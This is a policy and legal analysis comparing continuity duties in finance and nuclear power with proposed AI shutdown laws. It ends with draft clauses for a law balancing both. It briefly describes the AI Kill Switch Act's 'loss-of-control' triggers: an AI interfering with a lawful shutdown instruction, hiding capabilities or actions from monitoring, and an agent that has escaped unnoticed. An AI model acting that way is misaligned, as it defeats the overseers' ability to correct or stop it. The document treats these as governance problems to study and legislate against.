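The rules on market making contain a complete list of exceptional circumstances. Some affect the whole market, such as war, cyber sabotage or volatility extreme enough to trigger halts in most of a trading segment's instruments, and the exchange announces these. Others affect a single firm, which is excused if certain problems prevent it from maintaining "prudent risk management practices". These include technological issues, such as trouble with a data feed the firm needs for quoting.

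Cancelling all orders is not on the list. A firm is excused because of the reason it stopped, and the button itself excuses nothing.

Suppose an exchange trades continuously from 9:00 to 17:30, and a market maker has to quote for at least four hours and 15 minutes of that time. It starts at 9:00, but at 11:00 its price feed freezes and its algorithm keeps quoting old prices. The firm's monitoring system has to raise an alert within five seconds. A trader cancels every order and shuts the algorithm down, while other market makers continue quoting. What the firm needs next depends on when it can restart.

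| Restart | Time quoted that day | Share of trading hours | Position under the duty to quote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:30 | 5 hours | 59% | Met without any excuse |
| 15:15 | 4 hours 15 minutes | 50% | Just met |
| 16:00 | 3 hours 30 minutes | 41% | Missed, but excused by the frozen feed |
| Next day | 2 hours | 24% | Missed, but excused by the frozen feed |

If the firm had stopped at 11:00 because it was losing money in a falling market, and restarted at 16:00, it would also have reached only 41%. It would have had no excuse unless the fall was sharp enough to halt trading in most of the market.

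The trader can therefore stop first and deal with the legal question afterwards. She probably won't need the excuse, because the duty leaves more than four hours of slack every day, while a promise of 99.9% uptime for an AI model allows about 43 minutes of downtime a month. A looser continuity duty makes a safety stop easier even if the law doesn't mention one.

The weakness of this arrangement is that market makers may all want to leave at once, when prices are falling and investors most need someone to trade with. The exception for extreme volatility then applies to all of them. For liquid shares and some related products, an EU regulation requires exchanges to reward firms that keep quoting under stress, with the stated aim of limiting "a sudden and large-scale withdrawal of liquidity". Firms can still choose to leave, so the rewards may fail in a severe enough crash.

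At least one rule requires a system to disable itself if an algorithm repeats the same strategy more than a set number of times, and to stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. Recovery software does the opposite, automatically restarting whatever has stopped.

### A deadline for shutting down a reactor

A US reactor's licence includes technical specifications, which list the equipment that must work and set how long the plant may run without it. Hope Creek, a plant in New Jersey, needs four emergency diesel generators to power its safety systems if the grid fails. If one of certain generators is out of service, the plant may run for 14 days, provided a supplementary power source is available. If two are out, the crew has two hours to restore one. If they can't, they have 12 hours to bring the reactor to hot shutdown, in which the nuclear chain reaction has stopped but the reactor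 is still hot, and another 24 to cool it down.

The crew doesn't have to debate whether a danger justifies stopping, because the plant and its regulator already agreed on these limits in the licence. But a limit written years earlier can be wrong for a particular emergency. For example, the specifications might require the crew to switch off a damaged pump when it is the only one still cooling the fuel.

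The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed a general exception for such cases in 1982, and it is now section 50.54(x) of the federal nuclear rules. In an emergency, a plant may take "reasonable action that departs from a license condition or a technical specification". It may do so only if the action is needed immediately to protect public health and safety, and there is no obvious alternative within the licence that would protect people equally well. The crew could therefore keep the pump running.

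A licensed senior operator in the control room must approve the departure, under a companion rule that the NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* clarifies. The plant must tell the NRC within an hour but does not need its permission. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, contains the same exception for reactors licensed under a newer set of rules.

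Section 50.54(x) does not apply to a plant that is running steadily and has good reasons not to shut down, because no immediate action is needed. The NRC handles these cases through a separate procedure, the notice of enforcement discretion. The plant still violates its licence, but the NRC agrees temporarily not to enforce the limit.

Nuclear regulators sometimes prefer a plant to keep running. The NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2023), part of its enforcement manual, explains that a reactor is safest when either shut down or operating at power. Moving between these states can add risk. A shutdown can also strain a weak electricity grid, so the manual's 2019 edition gives special attention to shutdowns during severe weather.

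According to the 2019 edition, to get permission the plant must show that the violation will be temporary, that it could not reasonably have avoided the situation and that continuing to run will not add to the net radiological risk. It cannot use the procedure for convenience or to fit in planned maintenance. An NRC regional head or a delegate decides, with headquarters' agreement, and can withdraw the permission at any time. The original deadline still applies while they consider the request.

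### Hope Creek, 31 January 2025

The NRC's *Notice of Enforcement Discretion for Hope Creek Generating Station* (2025) gives a detailed timeline of one such decision. The plant took diesel generator A out of service for planned maintenance on 27 January. At 7:35 am on 31 January, the crew declared generator D unfit for use because of a problem in its lubricating oil system. With two of four generators out, the reactor had to be in hot shutdown by 9:35 pm.

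The NRC heard around noon that a request might be coming. The plant began reducing power at 8:15 pm, and its owner, PSEG, made its case by telephone at 8:30, asking for 28 more hours, enough to finish the work on generator A with some time to spare. The NRC agreed at 9:15 pm, 20 minutes before the deadline, reasoning that a shutdown would bring no corresponding benefit to health, safety or the environment.

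PSEG supported its request with a calculation. The NRC measures the added risk of running on as

added probability of core damage = (rate with the equipment out − normal rate) × time

The added probability over 28 hours was 3 in 10 million. The NRC's guideline is at most 5 in 10 million, which the plant would have reached after about 47 hours. Over a year in that state, the added probability would have been about 1 in 11,000. The permission has an end time because a fault that is acceptable for a day can be unacceptable for a year.

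PSEG also had to reduce the risk while the plant kept running. It promised to work on generator A around the clock and to avoid any testing or maintenance that could disturb the two working generators. It suspended welding and similar work that could start a fire, and every new crew had to review what to do if a generator failed. The forecast was for mild weather, so a storm was unlikely to cut the plant off from the grid.

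The plant did not need the extra time because Generator A was back in service at 9:21 pm, six minutes after the NRC agreed.

But generator D failed again. The crew found water in its oil on 20 February, and the NRC (2025) sent a special inspection team. In September the NRC cited PSEG for failing to identify and correct the fault promptly (*Hope Creek Generating Station*, 2025). Warning signs had been present since 23 January, before the plant took generator A out of service. The NRC rated the failure as having low to moderate safety significance.

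What happened later weakens the case for the original decision, because PSEG had told the NRC that it could not reasonably have avoided the situation. A regulator with 45 minutes to decide has to rely heavily on what the operator tells it. But the permission did not protect PSEG from the consequences of its neglect, because the NRC had reserved the right to act on the root cause and did so. Customers who lost power in California's 2019 shutoffs wanted something similar from the courts but did not get it.

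Such permissions are uncommon. The NRC's *NOEDs Issued to Power Reactor Licensees* lists 16 from 2020 to 2025. It marks only two requests since 2000 as denied, but this probably understates how often the NRC refuses, since an operator with a weak case can drop the idea after an informal conversation. The NRC (2026) published a revised Enforcement Policy in February 2026, so some details may have changed since Hope Creek's request.

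### Making banks leave a supplier

DORA, the EU law that requires banks to have continuity plans, also lets supervisors order them to stop using a supplier. This power, in Article 42, covers only suppliers that EU authorities have designated as critical, and supervisors can use it only at the end of a long procedure.

One of the three European financial authorities examines the supplier and recommends changes. The supplier has 60 days to say that it will follow them or explain why not. National supervisors then tell the banks that use the supplier about the risks, according to *DORA*, a guide by Austria's financial regulator, the FMA. If a bank doesn't deal with those risks, its supervisor warns it that an order may follow within 60 days.

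The supervisor may act only at that point, and only "as a measure of last resort", according to the text in Advisera's *Article 42*. It can require the bank to "temporarily suspend, either in part or completely" its use of the service until the supplier has dealt with the risks. If necessary, it can make the bank end the contract.

Before it decides, the supervisor must consider how serious the supplier's failure is, how long it has lasted and whether it was deliberate or negligent. It must consider whether the failure exposed serious weaknesses in the supplier's management or helped someone commit a financial crime. Article 42 also requires it to consider whether the suspension would itself endanger the bank's operations. Similarly, US officials must weigh the harm a recall of medical devices would cause.

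The bank must get enough time to change its contracts and carry out its exit plan. DORA doesn't set a number of days, because moving a bank's core records takes far longer than replacing a chatbot, but it requires the supplier to cooperate with banks that are leaving.

This procedure would be of little use when an AI has just started approving fraudulent payments. The bank itself would have to cut off the AI, which DORA already requires it to be able to do. Article 42 is better suited to a supplier that refuses to fix a known weakness.

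The order also binds only the banks, so the supplier can go on serving its other customers. Each national supervisor decides for the banks it oversees, so banks in one country might have to suspend a model that banks in another still use. The European Supervisory Authorities' *Guidelines on DORA oversight cooperation* (2024) divide the work between national and EU authorities, which should make such differences less likely.

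### The UK's critical third parties

The UK regime, which took effect in January 2025, lets regulators act on the supplier directly. The Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the two main financial regulators can then write rules for the company and order it to do or not do something. If it breaks a requirement, they can publicly censure it, or restrict or ban its services to financial firms.

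The same rules require the company to set a maximum tolerable level of disruption for each service that the financial system relies on. They also require a plan for ending such a service in an orderly way, including how customers would move elsewhere.

In principle, a British regulator could tell a designated AI provider to withdraw a faulty model from every bank in the country, while an EU supervisor would have to work through the banks. The British approach is more direct but leaves more to the regulators' judgement, whereas the EU's Article 42 lists the factors to consider and guarantees banks time to move.

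No authority appears to have used either power to stop a service, and both powers are recent. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), DORA's official text, has applied only since 17 January 2025. The EU's first list of critical suppliers, from November 2025, included the big cloud companies but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The British Treasury had designated no companies by January 2026, when a parliamentary committee urged it to designate the AI and cloud companies on which finance depends. There is no clear sign that either regime has since added a company because of its AI models.

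### Who decides, and what happens if nobody does

| Rule | Who decides | How fast | What it excuses | How service resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU order cancelling | The trading firm, with the exchange as a backup | Immediately | Too little quoting, if the reason is on the list | The firm restarts its algorithm |
| Section 50.54(x) | A senior operator at the plant | Immediately | Departing from the licence in an emergency | The plant returns to its licence limits |
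| Nuclear enforcement discretion | The NRC | Within hours | Running past a shutdown deadline | The plant repairs the equipment or shuts down |
| DORA Article 42 | A national financial supervisor | Months | Nothing, but the bank gets time to move | The supplier deals with the risks |
| UK critical third parties | Financial regulators | Untested | Nothing stated | The regulators lift the restriction |

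The people running the system make the fastest decisions, acting on a rule written in advance and answering for their actions later. A regulator can also act quickly. The NRC decided about nine hours after it first heard of Hope Creek's problem, and 45 minutes after the formal call began. It had inspectors who knew the plant, published criteria and a common way of measuring risk. AI regulators have no comparable way of measuring risk, since nobody can yet calculate how much running a suspect model for another 28 hours would add to the probability of disaster.

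The NRC also had a deadline that discouraged delay. Without its permission, the reactor would have had to be in hot shutdown by 9:35 pm unless a generator was working again by then. Generator A was in fact working by that time. Under Article 42, the service keeps running if the supervisor does not decide. Which default is better depends on how much harm a stop would do. Stopping is tolerable for Hope Creek and for market makers, because New Jersey could draw power from other plants and investors can usually trade with another market maker. A dispatch centre whose staff can no longer rank calls by hand has no such substitute, and a rule that stopped its AI whenever a regulator hesitated could be more dangerous than the fault.

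Deciding when a system is fit to return can be as hard as deciding to stop it. PSEG put generator D back into service on 9 February 2025 without being confident that it had found the cause of water in the oil, and eleven days later there was water in the oil again. An operator could easily make the same mistake with a dispatch AI, which can pass its tests and still misjudge a caller whose accent the tests left out.

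## What do the AI shutdown bills say about services that depend on the AI?

The main AI shutdown bills have detailed rules for making a shutdown possible but very little for the people who depend on the system. A 2024 California bill would have required developers to consider how a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. A 2026 bill in the US Congress would require an official to consider such disruption when writing rules, but not when ordering a shutdown. A British proposal from the same year treats disruption to critical infrastructure as a reason to shut an AI down, but does not address disruption caused by the shutdown itself. California's governor vetoed the state bill, Congress has not passed the federal one, and the UK government has rejected the British proposal.

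### California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, usually called SB 1047, passed both houses in August 2024. It would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train, and to expensive retrained versions of them. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown".

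A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model and every version derived from it, but only those the developer controlled. It would not have applied to a copy that a hospital ran on its own machines.

The bill's next sentence required a developer enacting a full shutdown to "take into account, as appropriate, the risk that a shutdown" of the model or of particular versions "could cause disruptions to critical infrastructure".

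A developer would have had to consider the disruption a shutdown could cause and be able to show that it had done so, but it could still have shut everything down. The clause did not require it to warn anyone, wait until a fallback was available or choose a narrower measure. The clause did mention particular versions, which suggests that legislators expected some developers to stop one version and leave others running.

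The bill also did not require a developer to find out who relied on its model, so a developer could in good faith have weighed every risk it knew of without knowing that a dispatch centre depended on the model. A single centre might not have counted as critical infrastructure, because the bill defined that as assets whose loss would have a "debilitating effect" on security, the economy, public health or safety in the state.

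Other parts of the bill would have given the clause some force. Each developer would have had to write a protocol detailing the conditions under which it would carry out a full shutdown. It would also have had to publish a redacted copy, which a hospital could have used for planning if the redactions left those conditions in. A developer that ignored the disruption clause would have broken the law. If that caused death or injury, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, which would be $10 million if the computing cost $100 million. Neither of the later proposals would penalise a company for ignoring the effects of its own shutdown.

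Companies that ran large computing clusters also had to be able to shut down the computing of any customer using enough of it to train such a model. They did not have to consider the disruption this might cause, although a data centre company usually knows even less than the developer about who relies on the model.

The bill also exempted a developer from its duties where they would "strictly conflict" with its contract with a federal agency. If a contract promised that a model would stay available without interruption, the developer could have argued that the promise overrode the shutdown requirement for that product. This exception is one of the few provisions in these texts that settle which duty gives way, and it put the contract ahead of the duty to be able to shut the model down.

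Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. One of his main objections was that it regulated models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings. Those criteria left out where a model was in use, which a developer would have needed to know to weigh the disruption from a shutdown.

California returned to the subject in 2026 with an executive order on 18 September and recommendations on 18 November. Outside a declared emergency, a governor's order mainly directs state agencies, and the recommendations are not binding. California would therefore still need a new statute to impose a duty like SB 1047's on developers.

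### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress on 23 July 2026. The House draft, dated 13 July, covers a company only if it runs an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, offers that system to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, would update these definitions every year.

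These conditions exclude the dispatch centre and probably the firm that built its software. So although the bill can require a large AI provider to be able to shut down its AI, it cannot require the centre to keep enough trained staff for a shutdown.

#### What counts as an incident

The Secretary can issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred outside structured testing. Unintended conduct by the AI counts if it kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. It also counts if the AI interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down or hides a capability or action from a monitoring system. The last kind is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the AI pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

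A dispatch AI that gives chest pain a low priority might not qualify under the bill until ten callers had died. Officials could try to call the error a loss of control sooner, since the bill's examples include an AI that disobeys instructions in a "high-stakes context". But it would be hard to describe a mistake such as misunderstanding an accent as a goal. The bill would probably not have authorised the June order against Anthropic's models either, because researchers had found the weakness in tests.

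The high threshold for shutdown orders gives dependent services some protection, because it makes orders rare. But it also means any order will come during a serious emergency, when officials have little time to find out who uses the system.

#### Where the disruption clause applies

The Secretary would have 90 days from enactment to write rules requiring each covered company to be able to stop its AI from producing output, end access to it, suspend particular users and shut it down. In writing the rules, the Secretary "shall consider" whether to require the graduated measures described earlier, including moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version, and the risk that a measure "could disrupt critical infrastructure".

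The first of these is the closest thing to a fallback in any of the three texts, but the Secretary could consider it and leave it out of the rules. Even if the rules included it, the duty would fall on the provider, which can keep an earlier version ready but cannot supply people to answer a dispatch centre's phones.

The duty to consider disruption applies to the rules, not to emergency orders. Under a separate subsection, an order need only be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". If the same incident occurred in a model that writes advertisements and in one that ranks calls for 500 dispatch centres, the wording of this test would allow the same order for both.

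The Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, but not the departments responsible for hospitals or electricity. A careful Secretary would consult them anyway. US agencies generally have to consider the important aspects of a problem, so a court might strike down an order that ignored an obvious effect on patients, but the model could have been off for months by then.

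#### Notice and appeal

Once the provider receives an order, it must notify each operator or user "to the extent practicable" and explain how the order might affect them. It must do this "as soon as practicable", so the notice may arrive after the AI has stopped. The provider may also have no contact details for some users, such as a dispatch centre that bought its AI through a software firm.

The provider would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the request would not suspend the order. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The provider could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. A service's backup could run out long before either process ended. In the invented drill described earlier, the dispatch centre's manual fallback lasted 2 hours and 40 minutes, while the Secretary's answer could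 come as late as a week after the order.

Only the provider can use these routes. After an order, the Secretary must report to Congress on the incident, the action ordered and the company concerned, but the report need not cover what happened to the services that lost the AI. The draft also has no rule on when an order expires or how the provider can get it lifted once the danger has passed.

#### A strong incentive to stop too much

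A company that violates the emergency provisions could be fined up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. A company that just meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI, so the fine could be nearly 15 times that amount.

There is no penalty for stopping more than the order requires. If a provider is unsure whether an order covers one version of its model or all of them, it has good reason to stop them all. Anthropic did something similar in June.

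The bill does not protect anyone from claims over the resulting interruption. The provider would have to rely on its contracts, and the dispatch centre would still be answerable to its callers under whatever law already applied to it. The bill tells officials to consider a company's good-faith efforts when they set a fine, but that provision does not help the company against a customer's lawsuit.

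S. 5417 and a bill from Representative Kean are also before Congress. All three bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first, though members can reintroduce them.

### The UK's last-resort clause

The British proposal is an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, the same bill that would extend continuity duties to data centres. Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled it as new clause 12 (NC12), with eleven co-sponsors from several parties. He worked on it with a campaign group, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

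*Alex Sobel's amendment* (UK Parliament, 2026) would allow regulations that let the Secretary of State direct the shutdown of a data centre or of AI systems running there. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important network had suffered a security or operational compromise, that an AI had caused or contributed to it, and that it posed a "catastrophic risk". Such a risk includes a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services.

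The clause covers an AI if it is available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to "providers and operators of essential services". It therefore deliberately covers systems that hospitals and power companies use, but it does not require the minister to consider what those organisations would do without them. Shutting down such a system could cause the kind of disruption the shutdown is supposed to prevent. That may still be the right choice if the AI would do more damage, but the clause does not require the minister to compare the two harms. Ministers could require this comparison in the regulations.

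#### Drills and restarts

The regulations would have to require data centres to install shutdown equipment, provide a secure channel for the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. The exercises are meant to ensure that a direction "can be received safely and implemented", so they would test how quickly and completely the AI stops, but not how many urgent calls a dispatch centre can still answer afterwards.

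Before a data centre could resume operations, it would have to report the incident and take steps to prevent another. This makes sense for the AI that caused the emergency, but a direction can cover the whole building. A hospital that keeps unrelated records there would then have to wait until the investigation ended.

#### Who can challenge a shutdown

The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of a direction and try to arrange a debate in each House. The High Court could also change or cancel the requirements and order compensation, but this route is tied to the powers for dealing with a suspected offence, such as closing premises or turning systems off by force. A company that obeyed the original direction would apparently have to use ordinary judicial review, with no special provision for compensation. This part of the clause does not mention customers that lose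 the AI, such as a hospital.

#### The Commons debate

The House of Commons debate took place on 16 June 2026, four days after the US order against Anthropic. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that several MPs worried more about kill switches controlled by others than about Britain's lack of one. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science and technology committee, cited the loss of Fable 5 as evidence that a foreign government's decision could disrupt British public services. The chair of the joint committee on national security strategy described the discovery that hundreds of buses in Norway and Denmark had kill switches, which could have disabled whole public transport networks.

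MPs nevertheless voted 255 to 77 against requiring a government strategy on reliance on foreign technology, as Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* reports. The bill went to the House of Lords without Sobel's clause.

#### What followed in the Lords

Lord Clement-Jones, Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding revived the clause there. Their version, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would also bind AI providers, and breaking the regulations could lead to up to two years in prison. The clause still doesn't provide for a fallback or for notice to dependent services. A numbering error ties the right to go to court to the subsection on prison terms instead of the one on turning systems off.

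Some of the same peers also wanted AI services to have a duty to keep running. Kidron and Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the digital services that the UK's network security regulations cover. Security under those regulations includes the ability to resist actions that compromise a service's availability.

A companion clause would require such an AI to be incapable of "resisting any action that, at a given level of confidence, compromises the availability" of data or services. Taken literally, this clause would forbid the AI from being able to resist attempts to take a service offline, while the other rule would require the service to withstand them. The peers presumably meant only to stop an AI from resisting its own shutdown, but their wording, like recovery software, does not distinguish a legitimate stop from an attack.

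The government's own amendments on suppliers take more account of dependence, although they are aimed at national security risks in general. They would let a minister direct an organisation that provides an essential service to stop using, remove or disable a supplier's product. The minister would have to consult the organisation and the supplier where practicable, and allow a reasonable period for each step. The direction could also require measures to limit the impact on the essential service.

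A hospital that received such a direction about its AI could explain what relied on the AI and would get time to switch, much as a bank would under Article 42 of DORA. But the minister could skip the consultation if consulting would harm national security. The minister could not use the power on a dispatch AI that misjudges accents unless the fault also threatened national security.

On 4 September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were considering going further, with powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. Three days later, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported peers' calls for emergency shutdown powers and the response that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology.

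The government then rejected the kill switch. According to a BBC report reposted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), the government argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the same system remained available or developers built it elsewhere. This argument is about whether a shutdown would work, not what would happen to British services if it did.

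On 19 October the government tabled an amendment meant to help it understand how AI security incidents happen and stop them recurring. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that consultation with industry and detailed regulations would follow. Smith's (2026) critical commentary, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says the new clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Officials might be able to use such inspections to find out which essential services rely on a model, if the regulations allow it.

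### The gaps that recur

The table compares SB 1047, the AI Kill Switch Act and the Lords version of the UK clause.

| | SB 1047 | AI Kill Switch Act | UK last-resort clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Conditions in the developer's own protocol | A covered incident that has already occurred | An AI-related compromise that poses a catastrophic risk |
| Who decides | The developer | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The Secretary of State |
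| Duty to weigh disruption | At the time of the shutdown, "as appropriate" | When writing rules, not when issuing an order | None |
| Fallback | None | A backup or earlier version, if the rules require it | None |
| Notice to dependent services | None | After the order, where practicable | None |
| Review | A court, if the state sues | A petition within 48 hours, which does not suspend the order; an appeals court within 60 days | The High Court, for forcible steps; a report to Parliament within seven days |
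| Protection from liability for the interruption | None | None | None, though the High Court can order compensation |

None of the three proposals requires anyone to keep a record of which services depend on which AI. Without such a record, an official can only guess what disruption a shutdown order will cause. Two other amendments in the Lords would make regulators collect some of this information. One would have the communications regulator consider how closely a data centre is connected to essential services. The other would have regulators assess how many operators rely on a supplier and how easily they could replace it. Both amendments are about deciding whom to regulate, and neither is linked to the shutdown power.

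The organisations that would lose the most from a shutdown also have no special way to object to it. If a provider earns $10,000 a month from a dispatch centre, it might see little reason to pay for a legal challenge on the centre's behalf. The centre would have to bring its own ordinary lawsuit, as Legion LegalTech did after the June order.

US law shields a power plant from liability when it obeys an emergency order to run. None of these texts gives similar protection to an AI provider that obeys a shutdown order. An operator that stopped using a dangerous AI before receiving an order would face an even greater risk of liability, because it could not cite a legal obligation to stop.

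The two 2026 texts also do not specify how long a shutdown would last. The American bill has no rule for ending an order, and the British clause makes a restart depend on an investigation with no deadline. A dispatch centre planning for a shutdown under either would not know how long its fallback had to last.

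## What would a law that protects both continuity and shutdown contain?

A law that protects both continuity and shutdown would require operators to keep essential services running, let them or the provider stop an AI that has become too dangerous, and remove the penalties that discourage a justified stop. It would also limit the orders a government can give. The six draft clauses below do this, and several borrow from the rules for electricity, trading and nuclear power. No legislature has enacted the whole set for AI. In the draft, "the Authority" is the agency that holds the shutdown power, and the time limits are suggestions.

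### Keep the service running, whatever the model

> The operator of an essential service must keep it at or above the minimum level its regulator sets. No law, licence or contract may require anyone to keep a named AI model running, but a contract may set notice periods and payments for withdrawing one.

Suppose the regulator requires a dispatch centre, at minimum, to answer every urgent call within a set time. The supervisor can then switch off the AI whenever her staff can meet that standard without it. The regulator has to decide in advance how much worse the service may get while the AI is off. Most current continuity laws don't specify this.

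A hospital could reasonably object to this clause. It may have spent a year testing one version of a diagnostic AI on its own patients, and the next version may behave differently. If the law protects only the service and not a specific version, the provider can replace the tested version with one the hospital has not tested.

The notice periods and payments are meant for this case. A provider that retires a model because few customers use it would have to give the agreed notice or pay towards new tests. The hospital would get no notice in an emergency, but in that case the version it trusts may be hurting its patients.

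### Decide which duty gives way

> A safety stop is a restriction or shutdown of an AI system by its provider, its operator or the Authority, in the reasonable belief that running the system would do more harm than stopping it. Whoever makes or orders the stop must take account of the services that rely on the system. A safety stop prevails over a continuity duty to the extent that the two conflict.

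If a health ministry orders a provider to keep a model available and the Authority orders the provider to withdraw it, this clause determines which order the provider must obey. The words "to the extent" preserve the rest of the duty, so a centre that switches off its AI must still have staff answer as many calls as they can.

Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, criticise lawmakers for leaving it unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. The definition above specifies who may act, but its test of "reasonable belief" is vague. The AI Kill Switch Act is more precise because one of its triggers is ten deaths, but a threshold like that can lead officials to delay a shutdown until people have died.

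A law could combine the two approaches by keeping the broad test for providers and operators, who can stop only systems they control. The Authority can affect every user of a model, so it would also have to show a danger listed in the statute, such as a threat to life or an attack on other computer systems. The list should cover harm to outsiders even if it began in a test. CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* points out that the bill exempts incidents during structured testing, although such incidents prompted it.

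A rule that always favoured stopping could also kill people. When the dispatch centre has only 12 call-takers, switching off its AI leaves 110 urgent calls an hour unanswered. The definition of a safety stop therefore depends on comparing the harm from switching the AI off with the harm from leaving it on. If the supervisor knows that the AI mishandles only a few calls an hour, switching it off is not a safety stop, so the continuity duty still applies.

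She will rarely know that much about the AI's errors, and the provider may not know that the centre exists. A court should therefore judge the belief by what the person could reasonably have found out in the time available.

### Protect people who stop in good faith

> Anyone who makes or obeys a safety stop in good faith is not liable for the interruption if they record their reasons at the time, warn affected operators as soon as practicable, and report to the Authority within 24 hours. This protection does not excuse earlier negligence.

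The AI Kill Switch Act has nothing equivalent, although the U.S. House of Representatives draft forgives minor or technical violations that a company corrects within 30 days.

#### Why a provider might keep a dangerous model running

Suppose a provider discovers a fault that gives its model a 5% chance of causing $2 billion in harm over the next month. The expected harm is 0.05 × $2 billion, or $100 million. The provider would bear only $20 million of that, because its contracts cap its liability and many victims could not prove what harmed them.

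Stopping the model for the month would cost the provider $10 million in lost revenue and $30 million in penalties for missed uptime. Its customers would lose $60 million.

Stopping the model would cost society $70 million, which is the lost revenue plus the customers' losses. The penalties don't count, because they only move money from the provider to someone else. Continuing would cost society $100 million, so the provider should stop the model. But stopping would cost the provider $40 million, and it expects to pay only $20 million for continuing, so it keeps the model running. If the law waives the penalties, stopping costs the provider only $10 million, so it stops the model.

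The waiver can also cause a harmful stop. If customers had no fallback and would lose $200 million, stopping would cost society $210 million to avoid an expected harm of $100 million. The provider would still stop, because it would be comparing $10 million with $20 million. A fallback that cut the customers' losses to $40 million would reduce the total cost of stopping to $50 million, making the stop worthwhile again.

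The same figures give the probability of disaster above which each party would want to stop. For society, it is the cost of stopping divided by $2 billion. For the provider, it is the provider's own cost of stopping divided by the $400 million it would have to pay if the disaster happened.

| Customers' losses from a stop | Society gains from stopping above | Provider stops above, with penalties | Provider stops above, without penalties |
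|---|---|---|---|
| $60 million | 3.5% | 10% | 2.5% |
| $200 million, no fallback | 10.5% | 10% | 2.5% |
| $40 million, with a fallback | 2.5% | 10% | 2.5% |

With these figures, waiving the penalties gives the provider exactly the right incentive if customers have a fallback. If they have none, keeping the penalties gives it nearly the right incentive, and waiving them is a mistake. The safe harbour therefore depends on the fallback duty, which limits customers' losses, and on the definition of a safety stop, which denies protection to a provider that should have known that stopping the service would do more harm than good.

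#### Carelessness before the stop

The last sentence of the clause is meant to prevent a provider from using the safe harbour to sell a badly tested model, withdraw it and leave customers with the losses. The US nuclear regulator takes a similar approach when it lets a plant run past a deadline but still punishes the neglect that caused the problem.

But a penalty for negligence can bring back the reluctance to stop. Suppose the provider in the example tested its model carelessly, and the fine for that is $30 million. If regulators would discover the carelessness anyway, the provider pays the fine in either case. Stopping then costs it $40 million and continuing costs $50 million on average, so it stops. If regulators would discover the carelessness only after a stop or a disaster, the provider keeps the model running, because continuing gives it a 95% chance of escaping the fine and costs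 $21.5 million on average.

Regulators can correct this with routine inspections, which find carelessness even when nothing has gone wrong. They can also reduce the fine for a provider that stops and reports promptly. Reducing it to $10 million would lower the cost of stopping to $20 million, just below the cost of hiding the fault.

### Use the mildest measure that will work

> A safety stop must use the least disruptive measure that is likely to end the danger in time. Nobody has to try a milder measure first if waiting for it to fail could cause serious harm.

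The right measure depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues explain that a provider can block a malicious user's internet address or access to the model, while responding to an agent that has escaped unnoticed may require several broader measures at once. They also advise officials to work out who controls each measure and how to check that it has worked.

In *AI is already too powerful*, Representative Ted Lieu (2026) defends his AI Kill Switch Act on similar grounds, describing its approach as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". The bill's text is weaker, because it mentions graduated measures only in its instructions for writing rules. The draft clause would apply Lieu's principle to the order itself.

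Officials may fear that a dangerous AI will do its damage while they work through the milder options. Whether they should try one first depends on how much harm the delay could do. Suppose a full stop is certain to work and costs customers $60 million, while slowing the model costs them $5 million and has a 70% chance of working. If *H* is the harm the AI does before officials learn that slowing it has failed, the expected cost of trying the milder measure first is

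$5 million + 0.3 × ($60 million + *H*)

This is less than $60 million if *H* is below about $123 million. *H* is well below that for an AI that misranks some calls. It may be higher for an agent that is breaking into power companies, and officials should then go straight to the full stop.

In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado (2026) wants officials to follow the procedure that security researchers use for software flaws. The government would tell the company about the problem in confidence, give it a fixed period to repair its safeguards, and take stronger action only if the repair failed. This procedure suits a weakness that nobody has exploited yet, but it would be too slow once an attack was under way.

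Maldonado also proposes that before officials restrict an American model whose weights are private, someone should show that open or foreign models don't already offer the same capability. If they do, attackers can switch to one of them, and the restriction disrupts customers without removing the danger. This check is useful for orders about misuse, though testing every rival could take weeks. It is irrelevant when the model itself is doing the damage, because a faulty model is no safer when others exist.

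### Make operators test their fallback

> The operator of an essential service must have a fallback that can maintain the minimum level for seven days. It must test the fallback twice a year, and again after any major change of staff, supplier or model. It must tell its AI provider and the Authority which service relies on the AI.

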